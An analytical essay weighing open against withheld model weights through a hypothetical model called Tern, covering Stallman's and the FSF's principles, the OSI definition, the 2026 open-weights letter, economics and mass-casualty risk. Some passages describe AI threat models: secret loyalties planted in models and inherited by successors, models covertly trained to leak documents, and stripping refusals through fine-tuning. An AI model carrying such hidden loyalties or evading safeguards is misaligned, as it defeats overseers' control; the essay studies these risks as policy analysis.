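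Suppose that the company lets the public use Tern through a website and keeps the weights on its servers. Stallman calls this service as a software substitute, or SaaSS. His essay *Who Does That Server Really Serve?* defines it as using a service that someone else runs in place of running one's own copy of a program.

The objection covers only a person's own computing. By Stallman's test, a job is the user's own if the user could do all of it without communicating with anyone else's computer, given free copies of the necessary software, all the data and enough computing power. Translating a letter and retouching a photograph pass the test. Buying something online fails because the shop has to take part. Editing Wikipedia contributes to Wikipedia's computing, and using a search engine means looking through a collection that somebody else assembled, so neither counts as SaaSS.

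Most work with a language model easily counts as the user's own computing, because a person with a copy of Tern and a large enough computer could draft a contract or check a proof alone. A chatbot that searches the web and summarises the results seems to be a mixed case, since the summary is the user's own computing but the search is not.

Stallman thinks SaaSS takes control from users even more thoroughly than nonfree software does. People who run a nonfree program at least have the executable, the file the computer runs, even if they can hardly study or change it. Users of a service don't have the executable. They must send their data to the operator, which has the same effect as spyware. The operator can also change the software at any moment, as if it had a back door into their machines, and can keep raising the price once they depend on the service. Encryption might one day let a server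 process some data without reading it, but the operator would still control the computing, and Stallman regards snooping as a secondary injustice.

Stallman (2023) applied this reasoning to language models in a message to developers of the Emacs text editor, writing that models on servers are all SaaSS and that SaaSS is always unjust. Ihor Radchenko had objected that some models need 64 gigabytes of memory or more, which many people's computers lack. Stallman agreed that a server may be the only practical way to run such a model and called this unfortunate, but said that it did not make the service just. His test already assumes that the user has any computer the job requires, so a lack of hardware cannot change the result. He wanted Emacs to tell people about the injustice and let them decide whether to use the service.

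Letting customers fine-tune Tern on the company's servers would not satisfy Stallman. He compared one such scheme to writing a set of changes to a standard program. Users would control the modified version if they could get the program, apply their changes and run the result themselves, but if they cannot take it away, it is "SaaSS all the way". Elsewhere he calls it crucial that people can copy their modified models to any other platform that can run them, since otherwise they are prisoners of the server.

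If a hospital rents a server, chooses the software and runs Tern there, Stallman treats the server as the hospital's own, so this is not SaaSS. The hospital needs the weights to run Tern this way. Using a copy of Tern that another company hosted and controlled would be SaaSS even if the weights were free. Publishing the weights would still help, because skilled users could then set up their own servers.

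### Secret models and hosted models

Stallman's views on private software and on services together have an awkward implication. The company normally does nothing wrong while it keeps Tern to itself, but it does schoolchildren an injustice when it lets them use the same model through a website, even though they gain an option they are free to ignore.

Tern itself need not become nonfree at that point. In *Network Services Aren't Free or Nonfree; They Raise Other Issues*, Stallman explains that a service is an activity and does not exist in copies, so the four freedoms make no sense for it. He compares it to a person's way of cooking, which others can't have a copy of even if they copy the recipe. If an operator runs their own program on a server without distributing copies, the program is free in the same trivial sense as private software. Yet he says a service that does the users' own computing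 is "always a bad thing".

Other moral rules have this structure. Nobody has to employ a cleaner, but anyone who does must not impose degrading terms, even if the cleaner would rather accept them than have no job. Stallman could argue that anyone who offers to do people's computing takes on a duty to leave them in control of it. He could also deny that the extra option makes users better off. The GNU Project avoids describing free software as an "alternative" to proprietary software partly because the word suggests that every additional choice is an improvement. If schools and employers come to rely on Tern, people who don't want to use it may find it hard to refuse, and programmers may have less reason to build a free replacement.

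These replies are convincing when a company could safely publish its model but hosts it to keep customers dependent, and less so when the company fears that a published copy might help someone cause an epidemic. Such a company can publish Tern, host it or give the public no access. Stallman's principles condemn only hosting, even though it is the only option that lets the public use Tern without giving the weights to a would-be attacker. If the company is right about the danger and also accepts his principles, it should close the website, and the schoolchildren would lose their tutor without gaining any control over their computing.

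The FSF's concession on medical data covers developers who withhold training data for valid moral reasons. It does not resolve the case of a company that withholds the model itself by offering only hosted access.

### Dangerous knowledge left out in training

The company might avoid the problem by publishing a version of Tern trained without papers on how to make pathogens more transmissible. Stallman gives this approach some support at the end of his essay on freedom 0. He observes that developers influence what people can use their software for when they decide "what functionality to implement". He says they may write programs that suit mainly good purposes, and need not write features that lend themselves particularly to activities they disapprove of.

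The comparison holds on the main point, because a person who receives the filtered Tern may run it for any purpose. Its poor coverage of pathogens makes it less useful but does not restrict the user's freedom. The FSF makes the same distinction when it says that freedom 0 has nothing to do with a program's functionality. The filtered model might also be worse at helping with vaccines, which would be a good reason to criticise it but would not make it nonfree.

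The comparison is weaker in that a programmer who decides not to write a feature usually knows what will be missing, while a company that removes papers from the training data is only guessing what the model will fail to learn. The company may remove useful abilities along with the dangerous one. But Stallman's permission does not depend on accuracy, and developers of ordinary programs also leave out things users would have liked.

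A developer may leave knowledge out of a model, but the licence must let users add it. If the company published Tern but prohibited anyone from training it on virology papers, it would be restricting freedom 1, the freedom to study and change a program.

The company can meet the FSF's demand for free training data without publishing any dangerous papers, because Tern's training data is the filtered collection. But the FSF's preliminary statement also covers the scripts that process the data, and the filter, a script that picks out the most dangerous papers from a large scientific collection, would be useful to someone looking for them. If the company published the filtered data but kept the filter private, people could still retrain Tern exactly as it is, but they could not check what the company had removed or make their own selection. The FSF has not said which of these abilities matters.

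A different company might train its model on the dangerous papers, publish the weights and withhold only those papers. The application would then be nonfree, but perhaps excusably. In the FSF statement quoted in *FSF announced basics of free ML Application definition*, personal medical data is only an example of a valid moral reason for withholding training data, so other reasons may qualify. This company's reason would be fairly weak, since the published weights might already reveal much of what the papers contain.

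### Weights built to resist retraining

Suppose instead that the company publishes the full Tern, after training it to refuse requests for help with weapons and to keep refusing even if someone fine-tunes it on harmful examples. The licence allows any change. Is Tern then free?

Of the practices the FSF condemns by name, tivoization is the closest to withholding weights. The word comes from TiVo, whose digital video recorders used free software but would not run versions the owner had changed. The FSF applies the term to any product that runs somebody else's modified versions but not the user's own. It says freedom 1 becomes an "empty pretense" on such a product. The software is nonfree even if its source code is free, because the owner cannot replace the original with a changed version.

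Tern resembles the recorder in that the company permits users to change the model but deliberately makes that permission useless for certain changes. The FSF tolerates programs that reject some inputs because users can remove the code responsible. Tern undermines this reason, since engineers who try to make a refusal permanent are trying to take away that remedy.

Tern differs from the recorder in other ways. TiVo's recorder checked whether the company had approved the software, so TiVo could still change the software but the owner could not. Resistant weights contain no such check. Users can change the weights and run the modified model on any suitable computer. The company that published the weights may find them just as hard to retrain as everyone else does. Many free programs are also so badly written that hardly anyone can change them, and nobody calls them nonfree for that reason.

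The FSF's definition of source code as the preferred form for making changes is a better comparison because it excludes deliberately obscured code. Suppose the company keeps a copy of Tern from before it added the resistance, and makes each new version from that copy. The earlier copy is then the preferred form for making changes, and the published weights are more like obscured code. By this reasoning Tern would be nonfree, though the FSF has not applied the rule to weights and does not regard training data as source code for them.

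To make Tern free, the company could publish the earlier copy too. But anyone who wanted an unprotected model would then use that copy, and the resistance would protect nobody. Publishing the training data and code instead of the earlier copy would be safer, because few people can pay to train a leading model from scratch. But this would meet only half of the FSF's demand. In its FOSDEM slides, the FSF asks that people be able to train a model further as well as retrain it from scratch, and Tern's resistance blocks some further training.

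The FSF would probably call a successfully resistant model nonfree, even if, as the company might argue, the resistance blocks only retraining for weapons and leaves people free to adapt Tern for legal drafting or a rare language. The FSF does not accept a right to modify that covers only changes someone else considers improvements. That rule concerns legal rights, so it does not strictly apply to a technical barrier, but its purpose still applies because the company has decided which changes users may make.

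### Government bans

A state might prohibit the company from publishing Tern or from sending the weights abroad. The free-software definition's passage on export regulations is relevant to the second case. In it, the FSF acknowledges that export controls and trade sanctions can limit people's freedom to distribute programs internationally and that developers cannot override them, but says developers "can and must" refuse to make compliance a condition of using the program.

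For example, the company could mention in Tern's licence that American law controls its export, but could not add that anyone who breaks the export rules loses the right to run the model. Under that term, a Kenyan who received a copy from a friend in Germany would have to obey American regulations to keep the licence, even where American law did not otherwise apply. The FSF objects even to a condition that currently has no effect on free software, because a later change in the law could make it restrictive.

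This forbids a term in a licence but doesn't settle whether the export law is just. It is even less relevant to a complete ban on publication, because there would then be no licence. A government that prohibited Tern's release would deny freedoms 2 and 3 to people in its territory, but the passage doesn't address whether its reason was good enough.

In January 2025 the FSF rejected the licence for Meta's Llama 3.1 model, partly because Meta used it to claim powers that belong to "lawmaking by democratically-elected governments" (quoted in Slashdot, 2025). So the FSF accepts that elected governments may restrict some uses of a model. Stallman also accepts laws against fraud.

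Those laws prohibit harmful acts, whatever tool a person uses. A ban on publishing Tern would also stop people who mean no harm, and a ban on running it would deny freedom 0 to a teacher as well as a poisoner. The movement has previously fought laws that take away users' control. In his interview with Hall, Stallman lists the Digital Millennium Copyright Act among the proposals it campaigned against, because the act made it a crime to break the digital locks that companies put on their products.

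A draft definition on the website of Free Software Foundation Latin America comes closest to condemning a ban. Under the draft, a program is nonfree for a person if the law requires permission to enjoy one of the freedoms and that permission is denied. The draft also calls it unethical for anyone to impose restrictions that substantially deny people the freedoms. Taken literally, this would apply to a legislature as well as a company. But it is a draft, and it does not address programs that could help someone kill thousands of people.

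Neither Stallman nor the FSF appears to have published a statement on mass-casualty misuse of models. Stallman's recent criticisms of language models concern their unreliability and the power they give to companies. The FSF came closest in its April 2026 post on responsible AI licences. As quoted by Slashdot, it argued that more free software makes people more likely to collaborate on tools that "do not pose moral dangers" and that help solve existing ones. This hopeful prediction is about most people, while the worry about Tern concerns a very small number of others.

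### Verdicts on each restriction

The table applies the movement's principles to Tern under each kind of restriction. A verdict is "stated" if Stallman, the GNU Project or the FSF has given it, and "inferred" if it follows from what they say about something else.

| Restriction on Tern | Freedom affected | Verdict | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence that forbids certain uses | 0 | Nonfree | Stated |
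| Training data or code withheld | 1 and 3 | Nonfree; use occasionally excusable | Stated, but the FSF's criteria are preliminary |
| Weights never released, no public access | None | Generally not wrong; arguable if the model is important enough | Stated for programs, inferred for weights |
| Hosted access only | None of the four, but users lose control of their own computing | Unjust | Stated for language models |
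| Dangerous knowledge left out in training | None, if users may add it back | Permitted | Stated for program features, inferred for training data |
| Weights built to resist retraining | 1, and so 3 | Probably nonfree, unless users also get a version they can retrain | Inferred |
| Law against publication or export | 2 and 3 | The licence must not require obedience to export rules; the justice of the law remains open | Licence rule stated, the rest inferred |
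| Law against any use of the model | 0 | Hard to reconcile with the principles, unlike a law against a harmful act | Inferred |

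## The case for open weights from security, competition and the spread of power

Most companies and researchers who defend open weights expect open models to make software safer and cheaper, and to keep a few companies from becoming too powerful. They do not argue, as Stallman does, that hosted access is unjust. Their way of arguing comes from the open-source movement, which split from free software in the late 1990s. The two movements accept mostly the same licences but give different reasons for them. Kühn (2024) writes in *Open Source AI Definition Erodes the Meaning of “Open Source”* that the Open Source Initiative (OSI) introduced itself as the "marketing department for Free Software". Kühn wrote the post for the Software Freedom Conservancy, a charity that defends the rights of software users.

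### Clauses 5 and 6 of the Open Source Definition

A licence counts as open source if it meets the ten criteria of the Open Source Definition. The Open Source Initiative (OSI) gives its reasons for them in *The Open Source Definition (Annotated)* (2006). Clause 5 forbids discrimination against any person or group, because the OSI thinks open-source development yields the most when the widest range of people can contribute. Clause 6 forbids licences from restricting use in "a specific field of endeavor". Its two examples are business and genetic research, and the current version, from 2007, still mentions genetic research.

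The OSI's main aim in clause 6 was to rule out licences that exclude commercial users. The clause also covers uses involving pathogens, though the OSI was probably not thinking about them. A developer who published a biology model and forbade its use on dangerous viruses could not call the licence open source. A book chapter on Safari Books Online, also titled *The Open Source Definition*, gives political examples. Abortion-rights activists might want to stop their opponents from using their code, and oil companies might want to exclude environmentalists. The chapter rejects all such terms, however good the intentions.

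Stallman would object to restrictions on use even if they worked. The OSI's published reasons appeal to the benefits of openness, so they would be weaker if some restriction did more good than harm. The OSI could still reply that a rule against all restrictions works better than one with exceptions, since every developer would want a different exception.

The definition only classifies licences. A company that kept Tern to itself would not break any of the definition's clauses, and a supporter of open source could think it was right to do so.

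### The Open Source AI Definition

In October 2024 the Open Source Initiative published a separate definition of open-source AI. It requires developers to release the weights and the code, describe the training data in enough detail for a skilled person to build "a substantially equivalent system", and list where to find any data that is public or for sale. They don't have to release all the data.

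Under the OSI's definition, the code must include whatever the developer used to filter the data. A company that removed dangerous papers from Tern's training data therefore could not keep its filter private and still call Tern open source AI. The FSF has left this question open.

In *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions*, the OSI explains that it lets developers withhold some data because it wants open source AI to exist in fields such as medicine, where the law often forbids sharing data. It also mentions copyright and Indigenous knowledge. Five systems, including OLMo, Pythia and Google's T5, passed its trial of the definition, but none is close to today's leading models. Meta's Llama 2 and Mistral's Mixtral failed, while BLOOM would probably pass if it dropped its use restrictions. Stasenko (2026), who runs the AI company Pleias, goes further in *The Commons we have not (yet) created*,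 writing that no open source AI exists in the sense that open source software does.

*The Open Source AI Definition* does not cover ethical and responsible use. An early draft had a passage headed "Out of scope issues", which called responsible development and government regulation "a separate conversation". The final text dropped the passage, but the OSI repeats the point in its answers to questions. The omission is reasonable, since a standard for what users may do with a system need not settle whether anyone should release it. The label "open source AI" is therefore no evidence that a model is safe to publish.

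Kühn objects that the definition is too weak, because without the training data the public cannot reproduce how a developer built the system. He thinks freely licensed public data would be ideal, but he is not yet certain that nothing less would do, and he expects the question to take at least a decade to settle. He therefore thinks the OSI should have published recommendations instead of a definition that companies will come to rely on. He blames the OSI's decision that a definition no existing system could meet would be pointless, because this gave influence to companies that stood to benefit.

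The OSI's account of the process partly supports his claim. Its board set a deadline of October 2024 and required examples of systems that already qualified. Two Meta employees were in the volunteer group that examined Llama 2, though Llama 2 still failed. Others have complained that the definition is too strict. The OSPO Alliance (2025) records in its slides the objection that people have made thousands of new versions of Llama without the training code. Those versions show that weights are enough for many kinds of change. Weights are less help to someone who wants to know what a model learned and from where, which matters for the security argument below.

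### The letter of July 2026

The best-known recent defence of open weights is *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, a letter dated 24 July 2026 and published by Microsoft. About two dozen companies and organisations signed on the first day, including Meta, Nvidia, IBM, Mistral and Hugging Face (AI News, *Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, IBM, others back open-weight AI*, 2026). Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 companies by 2 August. The later list includes Amazon, Google and OpenAI but not Anthropic, which published a reply in which it stressed misuse and authoritarian governments.

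The signatories argue that open weights let a start-up or a university build on an advanced model without training one, and save the most expensive models for the problems that need them. They expect competition to develop among sellers of chips, cloud computing and applications as well as among model developers. They also argue that customers gain control, because they can keep their data, adapt the model and avoid depending on one supplier. If attackers use advanced AI to break into computers, the signatories say, defenders need models of comparable ability, and closed models can also be stolen or fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect.

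The letter acknowledges the main drawback: "Once released, the weights are beyond the original developer's control", and altered versions are hard to trace. It concludes that governments should not prohibit open weights, but says little about options between prohibition and release. Its only example of misuse is cyberattack. It does not mention biological weapons, the case in which defenders would have the most trouble keeping up.

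Several non-profit organisations also published statements. The Linux Foundation repeated most of the letter's case on 27 July in *Open Models and Open Weights Are Foundational to Secure AI* (2026), and joined the Open Secure AI Alliance, a group led by Nvidia that develops open tools for securing AI systems. It added that openness alone does not guarantee trust, and that AI still needs testing, safeguards and human oversight. In *Why Openness Matters More Than Ever*, written for the OSI, O'Brien (2026) responded to talk of American restrictions by arguing that if Americans lost access to open models, people elsewhere would go on using them and Americans would be less able to study them. O'Brien expected small firms to suffer first.

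Krikorian (2026), Mozilla's chief technology officer, responds in *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?* to the argument that a developer can cut off a hosted model but cannot recall published weights. Krikorian points out that a company can cut off only its own customers, and says that the people it fears "were never customers". Most developers of the leading open models are also outside the US government's reach. This is a good reply to the claim that one company's ability to cut off access protects the world, but it overlooks that malicious people do open accounts with hosted services, and that a company can close those accounts when it notices them.

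### How much people use open models, and what they save

Krikorian writes that open models do about a third of the world's AI work for four per cent of the money. Both figures come from Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI*, but they describe a much smaller market than the world. *Mozilla Report* (Carey, 2026) explains that the usage data comes from OpenRouter, which handles nearly one per cent of global spending on API access to language models, according to *Revealing the Hidden Economics of Open Models in the AI Era* (Nagle, 2025). Its customers are mostly developers who have already chosen to shop around. *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* (OSI, 2026), citing the same Mozilla report, puts the open share of usage at 20 per cent. However, OpenRouter's records leave out everyone who runs a model on their own machines.

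In the survey that Mozilla commissioned, 79 per cent of developers used open models, but only 51 per cent had put one into a working product, compared with 63 per cent for closed models. Cost and privacy were their main reasons for choosing a model.

The price of using a model about as good as GPT-4 has fallen in three years from around 20 dollars to about 40 cents per million tokens (the fragments of words that models process), according to Mozilla findings reported by Business Standard (2026). Mozilla credits much of the fall to open models, since Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek cut prices in 2024 and others had to follow. Better chips and methods would have lowered prices anyway, so nobody can say exactly how much of the fall is due to openness.

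Nagle and the economist Daniel Yue found that closed models cost six times as much as open ones on average. They estimated that users would save about 25 billion dollars a year if they always chose the best model for its price and measured performance. A more relevant estimate for judging the cost of a ban is what users would lose if open models disappeared. This is much smaller, between 350 million and 1.23 billion dollars in extra spending on running models. The true cost would be higher, because this estimate leaves out the value of research and privacy, and use has grown since 2025.

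Download counts also suggest that open models are widely used, though how widely is hard to measure. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) counts 1.15 billion downloads of Chinese open models and 723 million of American ones by March 2026. Alibaba's Qwen models alone accounted for 942 million. Automated systems that fetch the same files repeatedly inflate these numbers, while a company that downloads a model once and uses it for years counts only once. About three quarters of the downloads were of models with fewer than ten billion parameters, which are far smaller than Kimi K3.

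### Whether many reviewers make a model safer

The Linux Foundation says that transparency has repeatedly proved more secure than obscurity. For ordinary software this is largely right. If an open-source web server has a flaw that exposes passwords, any programmer can read the source code, find the faulty lines and propose a correction. The maintainers publish a new version, and the people who run the server install it because the flaw threatens them. Public code does not guarantee that anyone will check it. Heartbleed, a serious flaw in a widely used encryption library, went unnoticed for about two years before researchers reported it in 2014, but anyone could then inspect the repair.

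Researchers can't find faults in a model's weights by reading them line by line, as they can with source code. In explaining why AI needed its own definition, the OSI says that language models develop behaviour in ways that are "often unpredictable and inexplicable". Outside researchers can question a hosted model thousands of times, but with the weights they can also examine its internal calculations and see how further training changes it. These are real advantages for safety research, but they reveal much less than reading a program's source code would. In its summer statement, the OSI also warned that people who have the weights but not the data and code may be unable to fully audit or secure a system. The July letter claims the benefits of outside scrutiny for open weights in general, though most are released without the data or the code.

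Repairs are a bigger problem, because old copies of a model stay in use. Old copies of software do too, but people who run a faulty web server usually want it repaired, whereas someone who wants help with a weapon prefers the version of a model that gives it. Even if reviewers found the weakness and the developer corrected it within a day, that person would keep the old file.

The comparison with software therefore holds for flaws that harm the people using the model. A hospital wants to know if its model misreads test results, and a ministry wants to know if someone has secretly trained its model to leak documents. Both will welcome a corrected version. The comparison also holds for the harness, the ordinary software that surrounds a model and determines what the model can see and do. Programmers can read and fix a harness like any other program, and the Linux Foundation is right that it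 has had less attention than the model.

Open models can also help to defend other systems. According to the Linux Foundation, when Hugging Face faced a cyberattack, its staff could not use closed models to deal with it, and managed to analyse it only because they had open ones. In *With Open Source Artificial Intelligence, Don't Forget the Lessons of Open Source*, CISA, the American government's cybersecurity agency, also saw significant value in open models for strengthening security. The Hugging Face incident shows that a hosted service may fail its customers in an emergency, but not how often this happens or whether the defenders could have managed with special access to a closed model.

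### The argument from concentrated power

The argument from power would apply even if closed models were safer in every other way. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the machine-learning teaching group fast.ai, made it at length in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), a response to a proposal to license the most advanced models. He argues that a general-purpose model is like a computer or a pen, in that nobody can guarantee it will never do harm. A regulator who insists on a guarantee must therefore stop people from using the model directly. The public then gets a narrow service, and only the developer's staff get the full model.

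Those insiders can study the model, fine-tune it and use it to build the next one. They also get more data from the public's use of the service, so their lead grows. Howard argues that if AI becomes as powerful as the supporters of licensing fear, this lead turns into political power. A company whose secret model handles most of what people read and write could influence what they believe. Governments would depend on the company for the information they need to regulate it.

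Everyone who wants power would then try to get the full model. Some would steal the weights, or use bribery or blackmail to get them. Some would seek jobs at the company or on the licensing board, and others would train their own model, which Howard thought in 2023 would cost about $100 million. He argues that control is futile and also concentrates power, because the weights would leak to the rich and the unscrupulous while law-abiding people went without.

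Howard also thought enforcement would become oppressive. People could pool the graphics processors in their gaming computers to train a model together, so the authorities would eventually have to watch personal computers. He would rather regulate risky uses of AI and protect the places where it could do physical harm. If a benchtop DNA printer could produce a dangerous pathogen, securing every such printer would be a big job, but a smaller one than controlling every computer.

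Howard asks, "What if everyone got access to the full power of AI?" and compares this to the Enlightenment's questions about education and the vote. He expects most people to use it to create and to protect. He is probably right about most people, but one person with a lethal pathogen can kill people who use AI well. Giving everyone the vote is safer because a majority can outvote a fanatic.

Narayanan and Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, rely less on faith in people. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, they criticise nonproliferation, their term for any attempt to limit who can obtain powerful AI. The knowledge needed to train a good model is already widespread and the cost keeps falling, so they expect that a state would need ever harsher measures to maintain control. When many applications depend on one model, a single weakness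 exposes them all, as when worms spread through computers running Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. A society that relies on secrecy will also be unprepared when the secret gets out. They prefer resilience, which means preparing to limit damage from any source, for instance by restricting access to dangerous materials.

They define nonproliferation broadly enough to include removing dangerous knowledge from a model and making it hard to fine-tune. But a developer can do both and still release the weights, and removing knowledge of pathogens from a model does not give any one company more control over its users. The argument about concentrated power applies much better to licensing and hosted access.

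Narayanan and Kapoor also qualify their support for open releases. They count them among the policies that help if AI develops like earlier technologies but might make a superintelligent AI harder to control. They advise governments to pursue such policies cautiously and be ready to change course. But once weights are released, a government can change course only on future models, so it has to be cautious before the release.

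In a later essay, *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention*, the same two researchers accept that restricting access to advanced systems might help in the short run, but they doubt it can gain more than a few months while open models are so close behind closed ones. A few months may still be useful if defenders use them, a point the essay makes about testing models before release.

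### Coups and national sovereignty

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) examines how one person or a small group could use AI to seize power if AI systems surpassed top human experts in fields such as weapons design and political strategy. Would-be dictators have always needed soldiers and officials, who can refuse orders. AI systems that did this work and obeyed one leader would remove that check. Someone at an AI company might also give its systems a secret loyalty, which later generations could inherit as each one trained the next. Or a few executives or officials might keep the best systems for themselves.

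Open weights would reduce some of these risks, though they would not stop a president from filling the army with obedient machines. They would prevent a small group from having exclusive access to a model. They would also give outsiders a better chance of finding a secret loyalty built into a model, because outsiders could examine the weights. Forethought warns, however, that detection could be very difficult even for auditors who can also see the data and training code.

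Forethought advises developers to share their systems' capabilities with several independent parties and to guard against unauthorised access to versions without safeguards. It does not recommend publishing the weights. A legislature, a court and a rival company could each have access to the best models without the weights being public. The danger of a coup is therefore a strong reason to oppose exclusive control, but a weaker reason to support open weights.

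National governments have their own reasons to worry about depending on a few companies. Surman (2026) wrote in *Mozilla President* in June that the American government had unnerved other countries by suspending access to Anthropic's Mythos. A country whose hospitals and ministries run on a foreign hosted service can lose that service through a decision it has no part in. Canada's national strategy prioritises open-source AI, the European Union has made open source central to its plans for technological independence, and Britain has announced a fund for developers. Mozilla counts 47 countries that restrict foreign processing of data for critical work.

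Keeping a model's weights on its own servers protects a country against being cut off. But it matters whose weights it chooses, and the most widely used are Chinese. Xi Jinping restated China's commitment to open source at a summit in Shanghai in July, according to OpenUK's *AI Openness Report July 2026* (2026). Beijing cannot switch off a copy of Qwen that a government has downloaded, but that government still depends on Alibaba for the next version and on choices about training data that it cannot inspect.

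### Computing power and oppressive states

One objection to the argument from power is that publishing weights does not distribute the computers needed to run them. Forethought estimates that by 2030 an AI company could afford to run millions or billions of copies of a system as capable as a human expert. A university with the same weights might run a few dozen. If power comes from the number of copies working at once, as it would in designing weapons or running a propaganda campaign, the company keeps nearly all of its advantage. The July letter implicitly accepts this by asking the government to expand access to computing power for start-ups and researchers.

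Open weights give people independence more than equality. A newspaper investigating an AI company needs only one copy of a model that the company cannot monitor or withdraw, and a single server may be enough to run it. This independence is well worth having, though it is less than the full power of AI that Howard hopes everyone will have.

Oppressive governments can also download weights. A secret police force could use an open model to read private messages and identify dissidents without any supplier noticing or objecting, whereas a company hosting the model could at least close the police's account. The dissidents would have the same model, but the police would have more computers and the power to imprison people. The largest authoritarian states can train their own models, so American restrictions would do little to stop them. Poorer ones gain more from open releases, so the spread of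 AI may concentrate power within those countries even as it reduces the power of companies abroad.

### Who profits from each position

Many of the letter's signatories would make money from the policy they recommend. Nvidia sells chips, Dell sells servers, and Microsoft, Amazon and CoreWeave rent out computing power, so they gain when more organisations run models themselves. Together AI and Fireworks AI charge customers to run models that other companies have published. Uber, Spotify and DoorDash buy AI and want it to be cheap. The letter does not commit anyone to publish anything, and Google and OpenAI signed it while keeping their best models closed. Cybersecurity Dive described the letter as part of a public-relations campaign.

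Publishing weights can be a way to compete. Meta's licence for Llama 4 requires any company with more than 700 million monthly users to get permission, which Meta may refuse at its discretion, according to The Regulatory Review's *Rethinking the AI Race* (2025). Almost everyone except Meta's largest rivals therefore gets the model free of charge.

Closed developers have just as much at stake. Anthropic sells hosted access, and open models compete with it at a fraction of the price. A rule against publishing capable models would remove some of that competition and do Anthropic little harm. Krikorian notes that the loudest safety arguments came at about the time models became cheap enough for the real competition to move elsewhere. But he dates the dispute to 2023, when prices were still high and Anthropic's chief executive warned Congress about open models.

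The non-profit organisations and academics also have some interest in the debate. Microsoft and Google sponsor the OSI, Nagle advises the Linux Foundation as its chief economist, and Kapoor is a senior fellow at Mozilla. Such interests are a good reason to check figures such as "a third of the world's AI work" before relying on them, though they do not make anyone's argument wrong.

### Answering to the evidence

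Stallman can hold that users should control their software even if this sometimes turns out badly, but people who defend open weights because of their good results have to count the bad results too. If publishing Tern would probably lead to thousands of deaths, cheaper software would not justify it. They would have to give up their case for that model or show that withholding it would do more harm.

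Even a small danger could outweigh the measured savings. Nagle's higher estimate of what users would lose without open models is 1.23 billion dollars. If that is a yearly loss, and an engineered pandemic would cost the world 10 trillion dollars, the expected damage would exceed the savings if open models raised the yearly chance of such a pandemic by more than about one in 8,000. This calculation leaves out the deaths a pandemic would cause, as well as the benefits of open models for research, privacy and protection from concentrated power, so it shows only that lower prices alone cannot justify openness.

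People who want restrictions must meet the same standard. They have to show that withholding a model would prevent deaths while other developers keep publishing theirs, and account for the risk of giving a few companies more power. The July letter calls for protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms", which is sensible for fraud or faulty medical advice. But the harm from a pandemic or a coup can't be demonstrated until it happens, so both sides have to rely partly on predictions.

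The evidence will also differ from one model to another. Most downloads are of small models, which provide much of the benefit in cost, privacy and local use, and a rule that applied only to the most capable models would not affect most of them. Such a rule is harder to reconcile with the argument from power. A small model does little to offset the power of a company that has a far better one, so anyone who wants to spread power through open weights needs the most capable models to be public, and those are also the most likely to help someone build a weapon.

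## The case for withholding weights that could enable mass-casualty harm

Most people who want some weights withheld worry about models that could help someone kill very many people. They have no objection to small open models, or to last year's large ones. Their argument therefore applies to Tern only if Tern could help someone kill on that scale. The argument has five premises.

1. Some models will give real help to people who want to commit mass killing.
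2. Once a model's weights are public, nobody can rely on its safeguards or monitor its use.
3. Nobody can undo a release.
4. Some people would use the help.
5. The public can get most of the benefits of a release in other ways.

The conclusion is that developers should withhold the weights of such models, at least until society can cope with them. This also depends on assuming that attackers would gain more from the model than defenders would, and that no other developer will soon publish an equally capable one. Many critics accept most of the premises but dispute one of these assumptions.

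### Real help and public information

*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) set out most of this argument when AI help with mass killing was still a forecast. Seger and colleagues expected future models to make it easier for non-experts to obtain known biological weapons or create new ones, but thought that the models of the time had arguably not reached the most dangerous level. Two years later, *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) reported that some leading systems without safeguards already beat experts on many virology tests. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang then ran Scale AI, which supplies training data. High scores on these tests show that a model knows a great deal about viruses, but not that it can guide a novice through months of laboratory work.

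People value language models because they do more than repeat what papers say. A model can pick out the relevant parts of a hundred papers, explain them to someone without a degree, and suggest why the last attempt failed. Critics often reply that the information is already public, since anyone can read papers on influenza and terrorists could use libraries before chatbots existed, but this overlooks the help a model adds. It is hard to expect Tern to teach a schoolchild as well as a private tutor and also maintain that it would teach a poisoner nothing beyond what is in the library.

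The objection is stronger if it focuses on what would-be attackers lack. They may already have enough information but lack practical skill, equipment or colleagues who will keep quiet, and a model acting as a tutor is less help with those. Whether a model helps enough to matter then depends on the model, and later models may be dangerous even if critics are right that an earlier one is harmless.

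### People who would use the help

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2019) explains why people may not be safe from a deliberate epidemic even though hardly anyone wants to start one. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, with no way to put a ball back. Most balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. For example, he imagines that physicists in the 1930s had found a way to set off a nuclear explosion with a sheet of glass, a metal object and a battery. Governments might have banned nuclear physics or confiscated glass, but sooner or later people would have destroyed cities.

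According to Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, if technology keeps developing, people will at some point acquire capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from doing things that almost everyone abhors, the world cannot reliably solve problems that require global cooperation, and people have widely varying motives. Devastation means an event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a drop in world output of more than half for over a decade. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

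Bostrom's paper supports the fourth premise with what he calls the "apocalyptic residual", the people who would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. They might act out of ideology, revenge or delusion, and a few just to see what would happen. He finds it plausible that more than one person in a million cannot be deterred, which in a world of eight billion would be over 8,000 people. This is a guess, and most of them would probably lack the competence or the patience. How many would need to succeed depends on the weapon. Civilisation could survive the loss of several cities, but a single group could destroy it with a pathogen that kills billions after one release. Aum Shinrikyo, the cult that killed 13 people with sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995, had also sought biological weapons, and Bostrom thinks it would probably have used them.

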